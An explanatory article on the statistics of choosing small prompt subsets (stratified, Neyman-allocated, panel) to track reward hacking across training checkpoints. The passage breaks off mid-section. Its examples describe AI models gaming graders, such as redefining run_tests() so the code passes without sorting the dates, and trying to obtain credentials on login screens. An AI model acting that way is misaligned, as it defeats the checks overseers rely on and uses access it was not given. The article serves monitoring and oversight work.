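# Choosing Small Prompt Subsets to Track Misbehavior During AI Training

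## What a cheap monitor measures during training

Developers who train an AI model often want to know during training whether the model is picking up some form of misbehavior. They usually run a set of test prompts on successive versions of the model and count how many responses show the behavior. A large set costs too much to run on every version, so developers run a small part of it to estimate the trend. Whether the small set's trend matches the full set's depends mostly on how they picked the prompts. Most of the useful theory comes from survey statisticians, who have long worked on the same problem with people instead of prompts.

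### Training, checkpoints and reward hacking

A language model first learns from a very large body of text, and reinforcement learning usually comes later. The developer gives the model a task, the model generates an attempt (a *rollout*), and a scoring program or a second model assigns the attempt a number (the *reward*). The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. This repeats over many thousands of tasks. The developer periodically saves a copy of the parameters, called a *checkpoint*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 uses the word "snapshots". The *base model* here is the model at the start of the run that the developer is monitoring.

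The reward is only a proxy for what the developer wants, so a model can increase its reward without doing what the developer wants. The US standards agency NIST describes reward hacking as convergence on "unintended solutions that provide a high reward". For example, a coding task might ask for a function that sorts a list of dates. The scoring program defines a function called run_tests(), loads the model's code, and then calls run_tests() to check the answer. If the model's code also defines a run_tests() that checks nothing, the new definition overwrites the old one, and the code passes every test without sorting the dates.

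The training algorithm can't distinguish a successful cheat from a correct solution, so it makes the cheat more likely next time. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) lists this reinforcement among the patterns of recent months. A behavior that is nearly absent in the base model can therefore become common within one run, which is the reason to examine checkpoints along the way. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports a related tendency in several checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model. Later checkpoints tended to follow whatever they believed the scoring process rewarded more closely than early ones did, and the paper argues for auditing checkpoints during training for this reason.

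### The cost of running everything

According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), one public leaderboard for agents (models that work through a task in many steps with tools) spent about $40,000 on 21,730 rollouts, or roughly $1.84 each. At that price, running a pool of 5,000 prompts once per prompt at 50 checkpoints costs about $460,000, while running a subset of 200 costs about $18,400. The cost of a single benchmark run on that leaderboard varies by four orders of magnitude, but at any given average price per rollout, the subset costs 1/25 as much as the full pool.

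Fifty checkpoints is a reasonable number. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) reports hack rates at 21, 35 and 67 checkpoints in three training environments, counted over several runs each, after keeping only checkpoints where the reward had risen by at least 0.05 since the last one kept. The Pythia project released 154 checkpoints for each of its 16 models, and Hugging Face quotes a 2024 paper by Perlitz and colleagues as saying that evaluating checkpoints can cost more than pretraining. Grading adds to that cost. *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) counts one generation and one call to a judge model per response. With the 72 prompts used in one of its experiments and 13 checkpoints, a single run takes 936 generations and 936 judge calls.

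Developers can also monitor the rollouts that training already produces, which requires no extra data generation. Anthropic samples these rollouts at every training step and screens them for cheating. However, the training tasks can shift while the model changes. When Anthropic charted how often its model reasoned about being graded during a run, it had to separate short episodes from long ones, because episode lengths had shifted and the rate differed between them. With a fixed set of test prompts, the developer knows that a change in the results did not come from a change in the prompts.

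### Level and trend

The quantity to track needs a definition before anyone can estimate it. Let the *prompt pool* be a written-down list of N test prompts, declared before the run. Fix one *grader*, usually a language model with instructions for recognizing reward hacking. At checkpoint t, prompt i has some probability hᵢ(t) of producing a rollout that the grader labels as a hack. The pool's hack rate is the plain average of these:

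H(t) = (1/N) × [h₁(t) + h₂(t) + … + h_N(t)]

H(t) is the *level* at checkpoint t, and H(t) − H(s) is the *trend* from an earlier checkpoint s to t. Developers need the level to decide whether the model is acceptable, but the trend is often enough to watch for trouble during a run, and it is easier to estimate accurately.

To see why, suppose the developer estimates H(t) from a subset of the pool. Imagine applying the same selection rule over and over, getting a different subset each time. The average of the resulting estimates may differ from H(t), and the gap is the *bias*, b(t). The average estimated trend is then

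H(t) − H(s) + b(t) − b(s)

An unbiased trend is one where the last two terms cancel for every pair of checkpoints. They cancel if the bias is zero throughout, and they also cancel if it is large and constant. Here is an invented case, in which half the pool is coding tasks and half is web-browsing tasks, and the model learns to cheat only at web browsing:

| Checkpoint | Whole pool | Estimate that always runs 3 points high | Coding tasks only |
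|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2% | 5% | 2% |
| Middle | 4% | 7% | 2% |
| End | 8% | 11% | 2% |

The estimate that runs high is too high at every checkpoint but still shows the correct rise of 6 percentage points. It understates the relative increase, since the true rate quadrupled and the estimate only a little more than doubled. The coding-only subset matches the pool exactly at the start but misses the entire rise, so its estimate ends up 6 points too low. Agreement with the pool on the base model is therefore weak evidence that a subset will follow the pool later.

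Practitioners already rely more on differences between scores than on the scores themselves. Anthropic runs about 4,100 simulated audit sessions per model and warns that the absolute scores partly reflect which scenarios it wrote, so they are "valuable primarily for comparing models".

### What a random subset guarantees

Four things can make the number on a monitoring chart misrepresent the behavior the developer cares about: which prompts are in the subset, which rollouts the model happened to produce, the grader's mistakes, and differences between the prompt pool and the situations that matter. Statistical theory accounts well for the first two.

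The simplest selection rule is *simple random sampling*, which gives every possible set of n prompts the same chance. Each prompt then has the same *inclusion probability*, the chance of ending up in the subset, equal to n/N. For 200 prompts out of 5,000 it is 4%. Since no prompt has an advantage over any other, the subset's average equals the pool's average over repeated draws. The draw also takes no account of how any version of the model behaves, so the guarantee covers checkpoints that do not exist yet, including ones where the model has found a hack nobody thought of. The bias is zero at all of them and the trend is unbiased. An engineer who picks 200 prompts because they look typical has no such guarantee, since nobody can say what chance each prompt had. (Rules with unequal inclusion probabilities can be unbiased as well, provided the average weights the prompts to compensate.)

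Unbiasedness describes the rule, and any particular draw can still be off. The typical size of the random miss is the *standard error*. For a yes-or-no outcome with rate p, measured on n randomly drawn prompts with one rollout each, it is very nearly

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

With a hack rate of 5.4% and 200 prompts, the standard error is √(0.054 × 0.946 / 200) ≈ 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points. The expected count is about 11 hacks in 200 rollouts. Roughly 19 draws in 20 will give an estimate within two standard errors of the true rate, here between 2% and 9%. This is precise enough to detect a jump to 30%, but not a drift from 5% to 6%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many prompts.

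The standard error of 1.6 points has two sources, which Wang (2025) separates in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. *Data noise* comes from which questions were drawn for the test, and *prediction noise* comes from the model answering the same question differently on different tries. Their variances add up to the total variance, and the split determines how much repeated rollouts help. Real pools with a 5.4% hack rate fall between two extremes. If every prompt has a 5.4% chance of producing a hack, all the noise is prediction noise, and ten rollouts per prompt cut the standard error from 1.6 points to 0.5. If 5.4% of the prompts produce a hack every time and the rest never do, all the noise is data noise, and the standard error stays at 1.6 because the extra rollouts only repeat the first result.

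Developers normally keep one subset, a *panel*, for the whole run. As Wang points out, every point on the training curve then comes from the same questions, so the curve's fluctuations include prediction noise but no data noise. People tend to judge a curve's reliability by how much it fluctuates, which overlooks the data noise. In the pool where the model hacks on each prompt either always or never, an unchanged model would produce a perfectly flat curve that could still be 2 or 3 points away from the pool's rate.

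The formula also assumes that prompts are drawn independently. Test prompts often come in families, such as twenty versions of one task with the names and numbers changed. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) measures how this affects scores on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark of school mathematics problems generated from templates. For sets of 100 problems, the standard deviation of the score between draws was 2.65 points when each problem came from a different template, 6.62 points with 20 templates, and 9.24 points with 10. Templates accounted for about three quarters of the variation in success between problems, so a second problem from the same template added little information. A developer who draws a few task families and runs every prompt in them to save effort should expect a much larger error than the formula gives.

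### When the subset contains no cases

A small subset often misses rare behavior entirely. Suppose the true hack rate is 1 in 1,000 and each prompt gets one independent rollout. A 200-prompt subset then shows no hacks with probability 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%. If the rate rises tenfold, to 1 in 100, the chance of seeing none is still 13%. A 95% chance of seeing at least one hack at the original rate requires about 3,000 prompts. Seeing no hacks in 200 rollouts rules out only rates above about 1.5%, at 95% confidence.

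Rates this low occur in practice. Anthropic reports that on a large family of agentic coding environments, cheating that earned reward made up about 0.06% of training episodes for Mythos 5.1, and between 0.12% and 0.44% for the earlier Claude models it compared. If those were the rates on a test pool, 200 prompts would show no cases 89% of the time at 0.06% and 41% of the time at 0.44%, so a sevenfold difference would often go undetected. The same classifier flagged *attempts* at cheating in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes, a rate that 200 prompts can measure to within about 3 percentage points. Counting attempts may therefore be the only practical option with a small subset, but attempts could rise while rewarded cheating stays flat, or the reverse. Anthropic accepts that no feasible number of tests would characterize the rarest behaviors well.

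### What no choice of subset can repair

Everything so far concerns how well a subset estimates H(t), and H(t) is the rate at which the grader *labels* rollouts as hacks. The rate at which the model really hacks can be different. Write *sensitivity* for the share of real hacks that the grader catches and *specificity* for the share of honest rollouts that it passes. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard relationship:

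labeled rate = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate

If the grader's error rates stay constant, the first term doesn't affect the trend, but the factor multiplying the true rate does. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge that wrongly flags 30% of negatives and misses 10% of positives. The factor for this judge is 0.6, so a true rise of 10 points, from 5% to 15%, is measured as a rise of only 6 points, from 33% to 39%. A developer who knows both error rates can invert the formula to recover the true rates.

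It is worse if the grader's error rates change during training. Suppose specificity stays at 99%, but the model's hacks become subtler and sensitivity falls from 90% to 45%. If the true hack rate meanwhile doubles from 5% to 10%, the labeled rate goes from 5.45% to 5.4%. Running the whole pool would show the same flat trend. This is plausible because Rogero reports that more capable models hack in more sophisticated ways. A correction estimated at an earlier checkpoint may not help either. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing a correction across models requires assuming that the judge errs at the same rates on all of them, and each checkpoint is in effect a new model. The remedy is to have people check a sample of the grader's labels at late checkpoints as well as early ones.

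Adding prompts does not remove judge error. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, analyzed 141 items from a safety benchmark with three judge models. He attributed 43.8% of the variance in the overall result to differences between judges and another 16.7% to judges disagreeing about particular items. In his simulations, ordinary confidence intervals missed the true value more often as the number of items grew, because they narrowed around an estimate that still included the judge's error. Using the same judge for the whole run should remove much of the between-judge part from the trend, since a uniformly strict judge is as strict at the start of training as at the end. Disagreement over particular responses is less likely to cancel, because the responses change as the model does.

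Messing treats the correctness of the judge and the coverage of the test as questions that require outside data to answer. Coverage is how well the pool represents the situations the developer cares about. Anthropic lists coverage gaps in its own audit: its simulated scenarios do not follow the distribution of real use, most are in English, and very long tasks and groups of interacting models get limited coverage. In Anthropic's training run, some computer-use tasks showed the model a login screen without giving it a password, and training rewarded attempts to guess one. Staff found this by reading rollouts. They then built a separate test around login screens, and every production Claude model they ran on it tried to obtain credentials in 100% of the tasks. A pool without login screens, and any subset of it, would have had a rate of zero for this behavior at every checkpoint. Adding such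 prompts halfway through a run fills this gap but changes which prompts H(t) averages over, so the developer has to run the new prompts on the earlier checkpoints too, or start a new series.

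## Theory: grouping prompts by the base model's outcomes

Before training starts, the developer can learn which prompts lead the base model to hack most of the time and which never do. A simple random draw doesn't use this information, so the number of frequently hacked prompts in the subset varies by chance, which adds to the standard error. The developer can remove that part of the error by first sorting the prompts into groups by how often the base model hacks on them, then drawing a fixed number at random from each group. Survey statisticians call the groups *strata* (singular *stratum*) and the method *stratified sampling*.

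### The procedure

1. Run the base model several times on every prompt in the pool and grade the rollouts.
2. Sort the prompts into strata by how often the base model hacked, for instance never, sometimes and often.
3. Decide how many prompts to take from each stratum, with at least one from each, and draw them at random within the stratum.
4. At each checkpoint, run the drawn prompts, work out the hack rate in each stratum, and average these rates with each stratum counting by its share of the pool.

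Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) follow nearly the same steps in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* to estimate a model's score on a benchmark. They have a smaller model answer every question 10 times, then sort the questions by how much the answers vary. Questions that always got the same answer form their own stratum. In monitoring, the base model replaces the smaller model, and the later checkpoints replace the model under test.

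Strata can also be based on honest success and task family, not just hack frequency. A prompt may show no hacks because the base model solves it honestly, or because the model fails at it without cheating. Hacking seems more likely to spread to the prompts the model fails at, since cheating may be the only way to earn reward on them, so it makes sense to put the two kinds in separate strata. Splitting by task family also helps, because prompts from one template tend to behave alike and the split guarantees that every family is in the subset. But each added variable multiplies the number of strata. Three levels of hacking, two of honest success and five task families make 30 strata, which leaves fewer than 7 prompts each, on average, in a subset of 200. A single prompt drawn from a stratum is enough to estimate the stratum's average, but not how much its prompts vary.

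*A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (Fogliato, Patil et al., 2024) proves that the best strata group items with similar expected outcomes, at least when each stratum's share of the subset matches its share of the pool. A monitor should therefore group prompts by their expected outcomes at later checkpoints, but these are not yet known, and the base model's hack frequency is only a proxy for them.

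### Why the estimate is unbiased at every checkpoint

Write N_k for the number of prompts in stratum k, n_k for the number drawn from it, and W_k = N_k/N for its share of the pool. Let ȳ_k(t) be the share of rollouts on the drawn prompts of stratum k that the grader labels as hacks at checkpoint t. The *weighted estimate* of the pool's hack rate is then

Ĥ(t) = W₁ × ȳ₁(t) + W₂ × ȳ₂(t) + … (one term per stratum)

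Every prompt in stratum k has the same inclusion probability, n_k/N_k, so ȳ_k(t) averages to the stratum's true hack rate over repeated draws. The sum of these true rates, each weighted by its stratum's share of the pool, is H(t). The argument holds however the developer formed the strata and chose each n_k, as long as every stratum supplies at least one prompt. Jerzy Neyman (1934) stated this as the only condition in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, and Liu and colleagues prove the result again for language models.

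As with a simple random draw, the estimate is unbiased at every later checkpoint, because training changes neither the strata nor the inclusion probabilities. If the strata turn out to be unrelated to later hacking, the estimate is less precise than the developer hoped but still unbiased. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about grouping a model's answers by its stated confidence. That confidence is often far off, but the paper's estimates of the model's accuracy still had almost no bias.

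The strata must not depend on the outcomes that the subset will later measure. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix, 2026) allows strata to use anything else known before the draw, including a machine's predictions of those outcomes. The subset must also not influence training. If developers train on the drawn prompts, or fix only the tasks where the subset showed hacks, the drawn prompts stop being typical of their strata.

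The variance (the square of the standard error) is a sum over the strata:

Var Ĥ(t) = sum of (W_k² / n_k) × [(1 − n_k/N_k) × D_k(t) + P_k(t)/m]

D_k(t) is the variance of the hack probabilities among the prompts of the stratum, which produces the data noise. P_k(t) is the average of hᵢ(t) × (1 − hᵢ(t)) over those prompts, which produces the prediction noise, and m is the number of rollouts per prompt. Drawing the whole stratum removes the data noise but not the prediction noise. With one rollout per prompt and a subset that is a small part of the pool, the formula simplifies to

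Var Ĥ(t) ≈ sum of W_k² × p_k × (1 − p_k) / n_k

where p_k is the hack rate of stratum k at checkpoint t. Differences *between* strata do not appear in it at all, so strata help most when the prompts inside each one behave alike.

### A worked example

Take a pool of 2,000 prompts and suppose that the true hack rates are as follows:

| Stratum | Prompts | Share of pool | Rate at the start | Rate later | Contribution to the rise |
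|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never hacked | 1,700 | 85% | 0% | 10% | 8.5 points |
| Sometimes hacked | 240 | 12% | 25% | 40% | 1.8 points |
| Often hacked | 60 | 3% | 80% | 80% | 0 points |
| Whole pool | 2,000 | 100% | 5.4% | 15.7% | 10.3 points |

The simplest way to divide 200 prompts among the strata is *proportional allocation*, which gives each stratum the same share of the subset as it has of the pool. Here the strata get 170, 24 and 6 prompts. The weighted estimate then equals the plain average of the 200 outcomes.

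At the start, a simple random draw has a variance of 0.0511/200, where 0.0511 is the sum of 0.0273 from variation within the strata and 0.0238 from differences between them. Proportional allocation removes the between-strata part, which cuts the variance by about 47% and the standard error from 1.60 points to 1.17. At the later checkpoint, the total is 0.1324, with 0.1101 from within the strata and 0.0223 from between them. The between-strata part has hardly changed, but the variation within the strata has quadrupled, mostly because the never-hacked stratum now contains a mixture of hacks and honest rollouts. Proportional allocation therefore cuts the variance by only about 17%, and the standard error from 2.57 points to 2.35.

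The strata are therefore most useful at the start of training, when there is little misbehavior to detect. In recorded training runs, the initial hack rate has predicted later hacking poorly, so a developer should expect the smaller gain. Still, Fogliato and colleagues show that proportional allocation with large strata never does worse than a simple random draw.

Grouping prompts by the base model's outcomes makes sense mainly when the developer wants to run the base model on every prompt anyway, or can reuse the results for several training runs that start from the same model. Liu and colleagues save money because their smaller model is much cheaper to run than the model under test, but a rollout from the base model costs about as much as one from a later checkpoint. Running the base model 4 times on all 2,000 prompts takes 8,000 rollouts, while monitoring 200 prompts at 50 checkpoints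 takes 10,000. The developer could instead use those 8,000 rollouts to enlarge a simple random subset to 360 prompts at each checkpoint, which would cut the variance by 44% both early and late in training.

### Neyman allocation and the stratum that gets nothing

Proportional allocation spends 170 of the 200 prompts on a stratum with no hacks at the start, which looks wasteful. Let S_k be the standard deviation of outcomes within stratum k, which for single yes-or-no rollouts is √(p_k × (1 − p_k)). The aim is to minimize the sum of W_k²S_k²/n_k while keeping the total number of prompts at n. Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, calculate how much one more prompt helps: going from n_k to n_k + 1 lowers the sum by W_k²S_k² / (n_k(n_k + 1)), which is roughly (W_kS_k/n_k)². If this gain is bigger in one stratum than in another, moving a prompt to the first from the second lowers the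 variance. No such move remains once W_kS_k/n_k is equal everywhere, so the best choice is

n_k = n × W_kS_k / (W₁S₁ + W₂S₂ + …)

This is *Neyman allocation*. It takes more prompts from strata that are large and strata where outcomes vary.

With the base model's rates, W_kS_k is 0 for the never-hacked stratum, 0.12 × 0.433 = 0.052 for the sometimes-hacked one and 0.03 × 0.4 = 0.012 for the often-hacked one. The allocation is therefore 0, 162 and 38 prompts. At the start, the standard error is 0.45 points, compared with 1.17 under proportional allocation. But the subset contains no prompts from the never-hacked stratum, which makes up 85% of the pool. If the developer keeps using 0% for that stratum, the estimate rises from 5.4% to 7.2% while the true rate rises to 15.7%, so the estimate misses 8.5 points of the 10.3-point increase. The proof of unbiasedness doesn't apply here because the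 allocation violates its one condition.

Neyman faced a version of this problem in a survey of Polish workers, who made up about 60% of some districts and 5% of others. He considered leaving out the 5% districts but thought this was not always advisable, because they might hold as many workers in total as the others, or more, and those workers' families might live differently. Similarly, the never-hacked stratum contributes the most hacks at the later checkpoint. One rollout on every prompt would produce about 170 hacks there, 96 in the sometimes-hacked stratum and 48 in the often-hacked one. Neyman recommended proportional sampling for the general case and warned that a wrong adjustment can give a larger variance.

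More recent work finds the same weakness in experiments with two groups, where a small trial run (a *pilot*) determines how to divide the main sample. Yamin (2026), in *When and How to Pilot*, notes that if all pilot outcomes in a group are the same, the estimated variance is zero and the group gets no further observations. For a yes-or-no outcome with rate q and M pilot observations, this happens with probability q^M + (1 − q)^M, or about 60% for a rate of 5% and 10 observations. Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, show that a small pilot can make Neyman allocation less precise than an even split, however large the main sample is. This happens when both groups vary about equally, or when extreme outcomes are rare, as hacks often are. Morikawa and colleagues simulated error rates between 2% and 35% and found that rules that treated the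 pilot variances as correct had up to 79 times the squared error of the best allocation.

In these papers, the zero arises by chance because the pilot is small, and a larger pilot would correct it. In monitoring, the zero can also be correct for the base model but become wrong during training, and more rollouts from the base model would not fix that.

### Allocations that allow for change

The easiest remedy, which Morikawa and colleagues recommend, is to set a *minimum number of prompts per stratum*. The minimum has to be substantial. A single prompt from the never-hacked stratum would satisfy the condition for unbiasedness, but it would represent 85% of the pool, and at the later checkpoint the estimate would jump by 85 percentage points one time in ten. Yamin objects that no single minimum works well, because a low one gives little protection and a high one loses most of the benefit of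 Neyman allocation.

Another remedy is to add an *offset* to each standard deviation. Liu and colleagues estimate S_k from the smaller model and make n_k proportional to N_k × (S_k + 0.75). A yes-or-no outcome has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the offset is larger than the estimate and keeps the allocation fairly close to proportional.

The developer can also *pool the variance estimates*, replacing each stratum's variance with an average of that variance and a common value. Morikawa and colleagues do this with a statistical prior, which can use the average pilot variance as the common value and gives the stratum's own data more weight as they accumulate. Choi and colleagues use a lighter correction, adding half a success and half a failure to each stratum's pilot results so that no estimated variance is exactly zero. This works for pilots of 10, but its effect shrinks as the pilot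 grows. After 6,800 rollouts without a hack (4 for each of the 1,700 prompts), it would give the never-hacked stratum only about 20 of the 200 prompts. For monitoring, the common variance needs a fixed weight, however much base-model data there is, because it has to allow for future change.

The table compares the allocations in the example. "Half pooled" means each variance is the average of the stratum's own variance and the pool-wide within-stratum variance of 0.0273.

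| Allocation | Never / sometimes / often hacked | Standard error at the start | Standard error later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random draw | varies | 1.60 points | 2.57 points |
| Proportional | 170 / 24 / 6 | 1.17 | 2.35 |
| Neyman, base variances | 0 / 162 / 38 | 0.45 | 8.5 points too low on average |
| Neyman, minimum of 20 | 20 / 146 / 34 | 0.48 | 5.73 |
| Offset of 0.75 | 157 / 35 / 8 | 0.98 | 2.30 |
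| Half pooled | 134 / 53 / 13 | 0.79 | 2.37 |

The standard errors leave out the factor 1 − n_k/N_k, which would lower some of them. A minimum of 20 makes the estimate unbiased again, but at the later checkpoint it is about as precise as a simple random draw of 40 prompts. The offset does slightly better than proportional allocation at both checkpoints, partly by luck, because its allocation of 157, 35 and 8 is almost exactly the best one for the later rates.

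An error bound from Choi and colleagues also favors staying near proportional allocation. The bound holds whatever the hack rates are, and so at every future checkpoint. Its width depends only on the sum of W_k²/n_k, which proportional allocation minimizes. With 200 prompts, the bound is 9.6 points at 95% confidence under proportional allocation and 26 points under Neyman allocation with a minimum of 20. Both figures are pessimistic, but they show how much looser the bound becomes when relying on the base model's variances. Fogliato and colleagues likewise advise caution with Neyman allocation when the data to be tested may differ from the data behind the predictions. Training makes such a difference almost certain, so proportional allocation is the sensible default, perhaps with a modest tilt toward strata where the base model's outcomes vary.

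Even with a good allocation, the reported standard error can be too small, because developers usually estimate the variance from the drawn prompts. If the 170 prompts from the never-hacked stratum produce no hacks, the estimated variance for that stratum is zero, and the standard error includes no uncertainty from it, although it makes up 85% of the pool. Yet the stratum's true hack rate could be as high as 1.75% (at 95% confidence), which would add 1.5 percentage points to the pool's rate.

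### Stratifying and selecting

A developer who groups prompts by the base model's behavior can easily start choosing prompts by it too. They might drop the never-hacked prompts because they seem uninformative, or keep only those so that any hack stands out. Both choices give some prompts an inclusion probability of zero, which no weighting can correct. Drawing equal numbers from each stratum is legitimate, but a developer might then mistakenly report the plain average of the outcomes.

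The next table shows the average result of each choice. The middle column uses the later rates from the example. The last column uses a different scenario, in which the model learns a new hack and loses an old one. As a result, the hacking rate rises to 10% in the never-hacked stratum, stays at 25% in the sometimes-hacked stratum and falls from 80% to 40% in the often-hacked stratum.

| Subset | Start | Later, as in the example | Later, if an old hack fades |
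|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 5.4% | 15.7% (+10.3) | 12.7% (+7.3) |
| Never-hacked prompts dropped | 36.0% | 48.0% (+12.0) | 28.0% (−8.0) |
| Only never-hacked prompts kept | 0% | 10.0% (+10.0) | 10.0% (+10.0) |
| Equal numbers, unweighted | 35.0% | 43.3% (+8.3) | 25.0% (−10.0) |
| Equal numbers, weighted | 5.4% | 15.7% (+10.3) | 12.7% (+7.3) |

All the trends in the middle column look tolerable, but only by coincidence. The subset that drops the never-hacked prompts would show the same 12-point rise whether hacking in the missing 1,700 prompts stayed at 0% (a true rise of 1.8 points) or reached 30% (27.3 points). In the last column, two of the subsets show a clear fall while the pool's rate more than doubles. The subset of never-hacked prompts rises, as the pool does, but its curve starts at zero and so can never show an improvement.

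The unweighted average is wrong because it gives each stratum's change the weight n_k/n instead of W_k. The often-hacked prompts are 3% of the pool but a third of the subset, so their 40-point drop gets about eleven times the weight it should. The developer knows both weights, so correcting the average requires no extra data. A developer who wants to track the often-hacked prompts specifically can plot them as a separate, clearly labeled curve.

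### Regression to the mean

Selecting prompts by their results also inflates their measured hack rate, even if the model never changes. Suppose the true hack rate is 10% on every prompt in the pool. The developer runs the base model 4 times per prompt and keeps the prompts with at least one hack. The chance of at least one hack is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34.4%, so the developer keeps about a third of the prompts. These prompts contain all the hacks, so their measured hack rate is 0.10/0.344, or 29%. On fresh rollouts, their rate is 10%. If the developer plots the screening result as the first point and the next checkpoint as the second, hacking seems to fall from 29% to 10%, even though the true rate was 10% throughout.

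This is usually called *regression to the mean*. Selecting prompts for extreme results partly selects for luck, which doesn't carry over to fresh rollouts. The effect also works in the other direction. Prompts with no hacks in 4 rollouts go from 0% at screening to 10% on fresh rollouts, which looks like the onset of reward hacking. In a real pool the prompts do differ, so only part of the gap between the two groups disappears. If half the prompts have a true rate of 20% and half have a rate of zero, those with at least one hack average 34% at screening and 20% afterwards. More screening rollouts shrink the effect. With 16 rollouts instead of 4 in the uniform pool, the selected prompts average 12% at screening instead of 29%.

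The remedy is a *fresh baseline*, in which the developer runs the base model again on the chosen subset and uses only the new rollouts for the first point on the chart. For 200 prompts this requires 200 more rollouts, which is few compared with the screening. A fresh baseline removes the false fall, but it does not make a selected subset representative of the pool.

Stratified sampling is less exposed to this bias because the developer keeps every stratum. In the uniform pool, 65.6% of the prompts go into the never-hacked stratum and appear to rise by 10 points, while the other 34.4% appear to fall by 19.1 points. Weighted by the strata's shares, these false changes cancel exactly. The average of all the screening rollouts is therefore a valid estimate of H at the start, and it is precise because it includes every prompt. The curves for single strata still need the fresh baseline, as does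 any unweighted average, because the false changes cancel only when weighted by the strata's shares.

### Weighting after the draw

A developer who already has a simple random subset can still use the base model's outcomes through *post-stratification*. The developer sorts the pool into strata, counts the drawn prompts in each, and computes the weighted estimate with those counts. Suppose 200 randomly drawn prompts include 10 often-hacked ones instead of the expected 6, along with 24 sometimes-hacked and 166 never-hacked ones. The plain average would be about 7.0% at the start and 17.1% later, while the weighted estimate would be about 5.4% and 15.7%. Post-stratification is usually about as precise as proportional allocation. If a stratum has no drawn prompts, the developer has to merge it with a neighboring one. The strata should be final before anyone looks at the later results.

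Fogliato and colleagues describe an alternative, the *difference estimator*, which needs no strata. It adds the average prediction over the whole pool to the average prediction error on the subset. With the base model's hack frequencies as predictions, this is the pool's average rate at the start plus the average change on the drawn prompts. For the 200 prompts above, the average change is 10.1 points, so the estimate is 5.4% + 10.1% = 15.5%. The estimator is unbiased for a simple random subset even if the predictions are bad, but bad predictions can make it less precise than the plain average. Fogliato and colleagues saw this loss of precision on some image tasks with predictions that weren't calibrated against real outcomes.

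Neither method can ensure that a hand-picked subset is representative. Weighting corrects for how many prompts come from each stratum, but the hand-picked prompts may still differ from the rest of their stratum, and the developer cannot check this without running the other prompts.

### When to re-stratify

Old strata do not bias the estimate, so a developer never has to replace them. New strata can make the estimate more precise, especially once hack rates vary widely within a stratum or the strata no longer differ from each other. Rerunning the full pool with one rollout per prompt takes 2,000 rollouts, as many as running the 200-prompt subset at ten checkpoints, so a developer would rerun it once or twice in a training run.

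The approach that takes the least compute is to keep the same drawn prompts, form new strata from the new full run, and change only the prompts' weights. The full run can supply the estimate at its own checkpoint. If the developer draws new prompts instead, the new subset has its own random error, so the switch may cause a jump on the chart. The developer can measure that jump by running both subsets at the changeover.

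More care is needed if the developer uses results from the subset to decide where to add prompts. Suppose hacks appear in the never-hacked stratum and the developer responds by drawing 100 more prompts from it. The decision to expand depended partly on chance outcomes among the original 170 prompts, and Choi and colleagues show that simply averaging old and new outcomes can introduce bias. In their solution, the old prompts represent only themselves, and the new ones represent the rest of the stratum. Here the stratum's rate would be (170 × old average + 1,530 × new average)/1,700, with both averages taken at the current checkpoint. The old prompts then carry only a tenth of the weight, so the estimate's precision depends mostly on the 100 new ones. A developer can avoid the problem by fixing the date of the re-stratification and the number of new prompts before the run.

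## Theory: measuring change from one checkpoint to the next

The standard errors so far describe single checkpoints, but a developer watching a run mostly compares checkpoints. The error of a comparison depends on whether the two estimates came from the same prompts. The developer can keep one subset (a panel) for the whole run, draw a fresh random subset at every checkpoint, or use a *rotating panel*, replacing part of the subset at each round and keeping the rest. If the draws are random, all three designs give an unbiased trend, so the choice depends on random error and on how useful the prompts remain over a long run.

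### The variance of a change

Let ȳ(s) and ȳ(t) be the subset's hack rates at checkpoints s and t. The variance of the measured change is

Var[ȳ(t) − ȳ(s)] = Var ȳ(t) + Var ȳ(s) − 2 × Cov[ȳ(s), ȳ(t)]

With fresh subsets, the two estimates are independent, so their covariance is zero. With a panel of n prompts, the covariance is C/n, where C is the average of hᵢ(s) × hᵢ(t) over the pool, minus H(s) × H(t). C is positive when the model tends to hack the same prompts more often than average at both s and t. Luck in individual rollouts doesn't affect C, because the model generates new rollouts at each checkpoint. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives the same term for two models that answer the same questions, and describes the reduction in variance as "free".

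In the 2,000-prompt example, where the hack rate rises from 5.4% to 15.7%, the outcome variances are 0.0511 and 0.1324, and C is 0.0227. For simple random subsets of 200 with one rollout per prompt:

- Fresh subsets: √((0.0511 + 0.1324)/200) ≈ 3.0 points
- Panel: √((0.0511 + 0.1324 − 2 × 0.0227)/200) ≈ 2.6 points

The panel cuts the variance by 25%, which is useful but modest. Stratifying by the base model's outcomes removes much of the same error, and fresh subsets with proportional allocation also have an error of 2.6 points in this example. A developer who already stratifies therefore gains less by keeping a panel, although prompts within real strata still differ, and a panel removes some of that variation too.

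### More rollouts, and behavior that moves

The panel lowers variance only by reducing data noise. With one rollout per prompt, most of the variance is prediction noise, which subtraction can't remove. Extra rollouts shrink the prediction noise, so the panel removes a larger share of the remaining variance.

How much larger depends on how the rise is spread over the prompts. Suppose first that every never-hacked prompt goes from a 0% to a 10% chance of a hack. Alternatively, a tenth of those prompts go from 0% to 100% and the rest stay at zero. The pool's hack rate is the same in both cases, and so is the standard error with one rollout, but the cases separate as rollouts are added:

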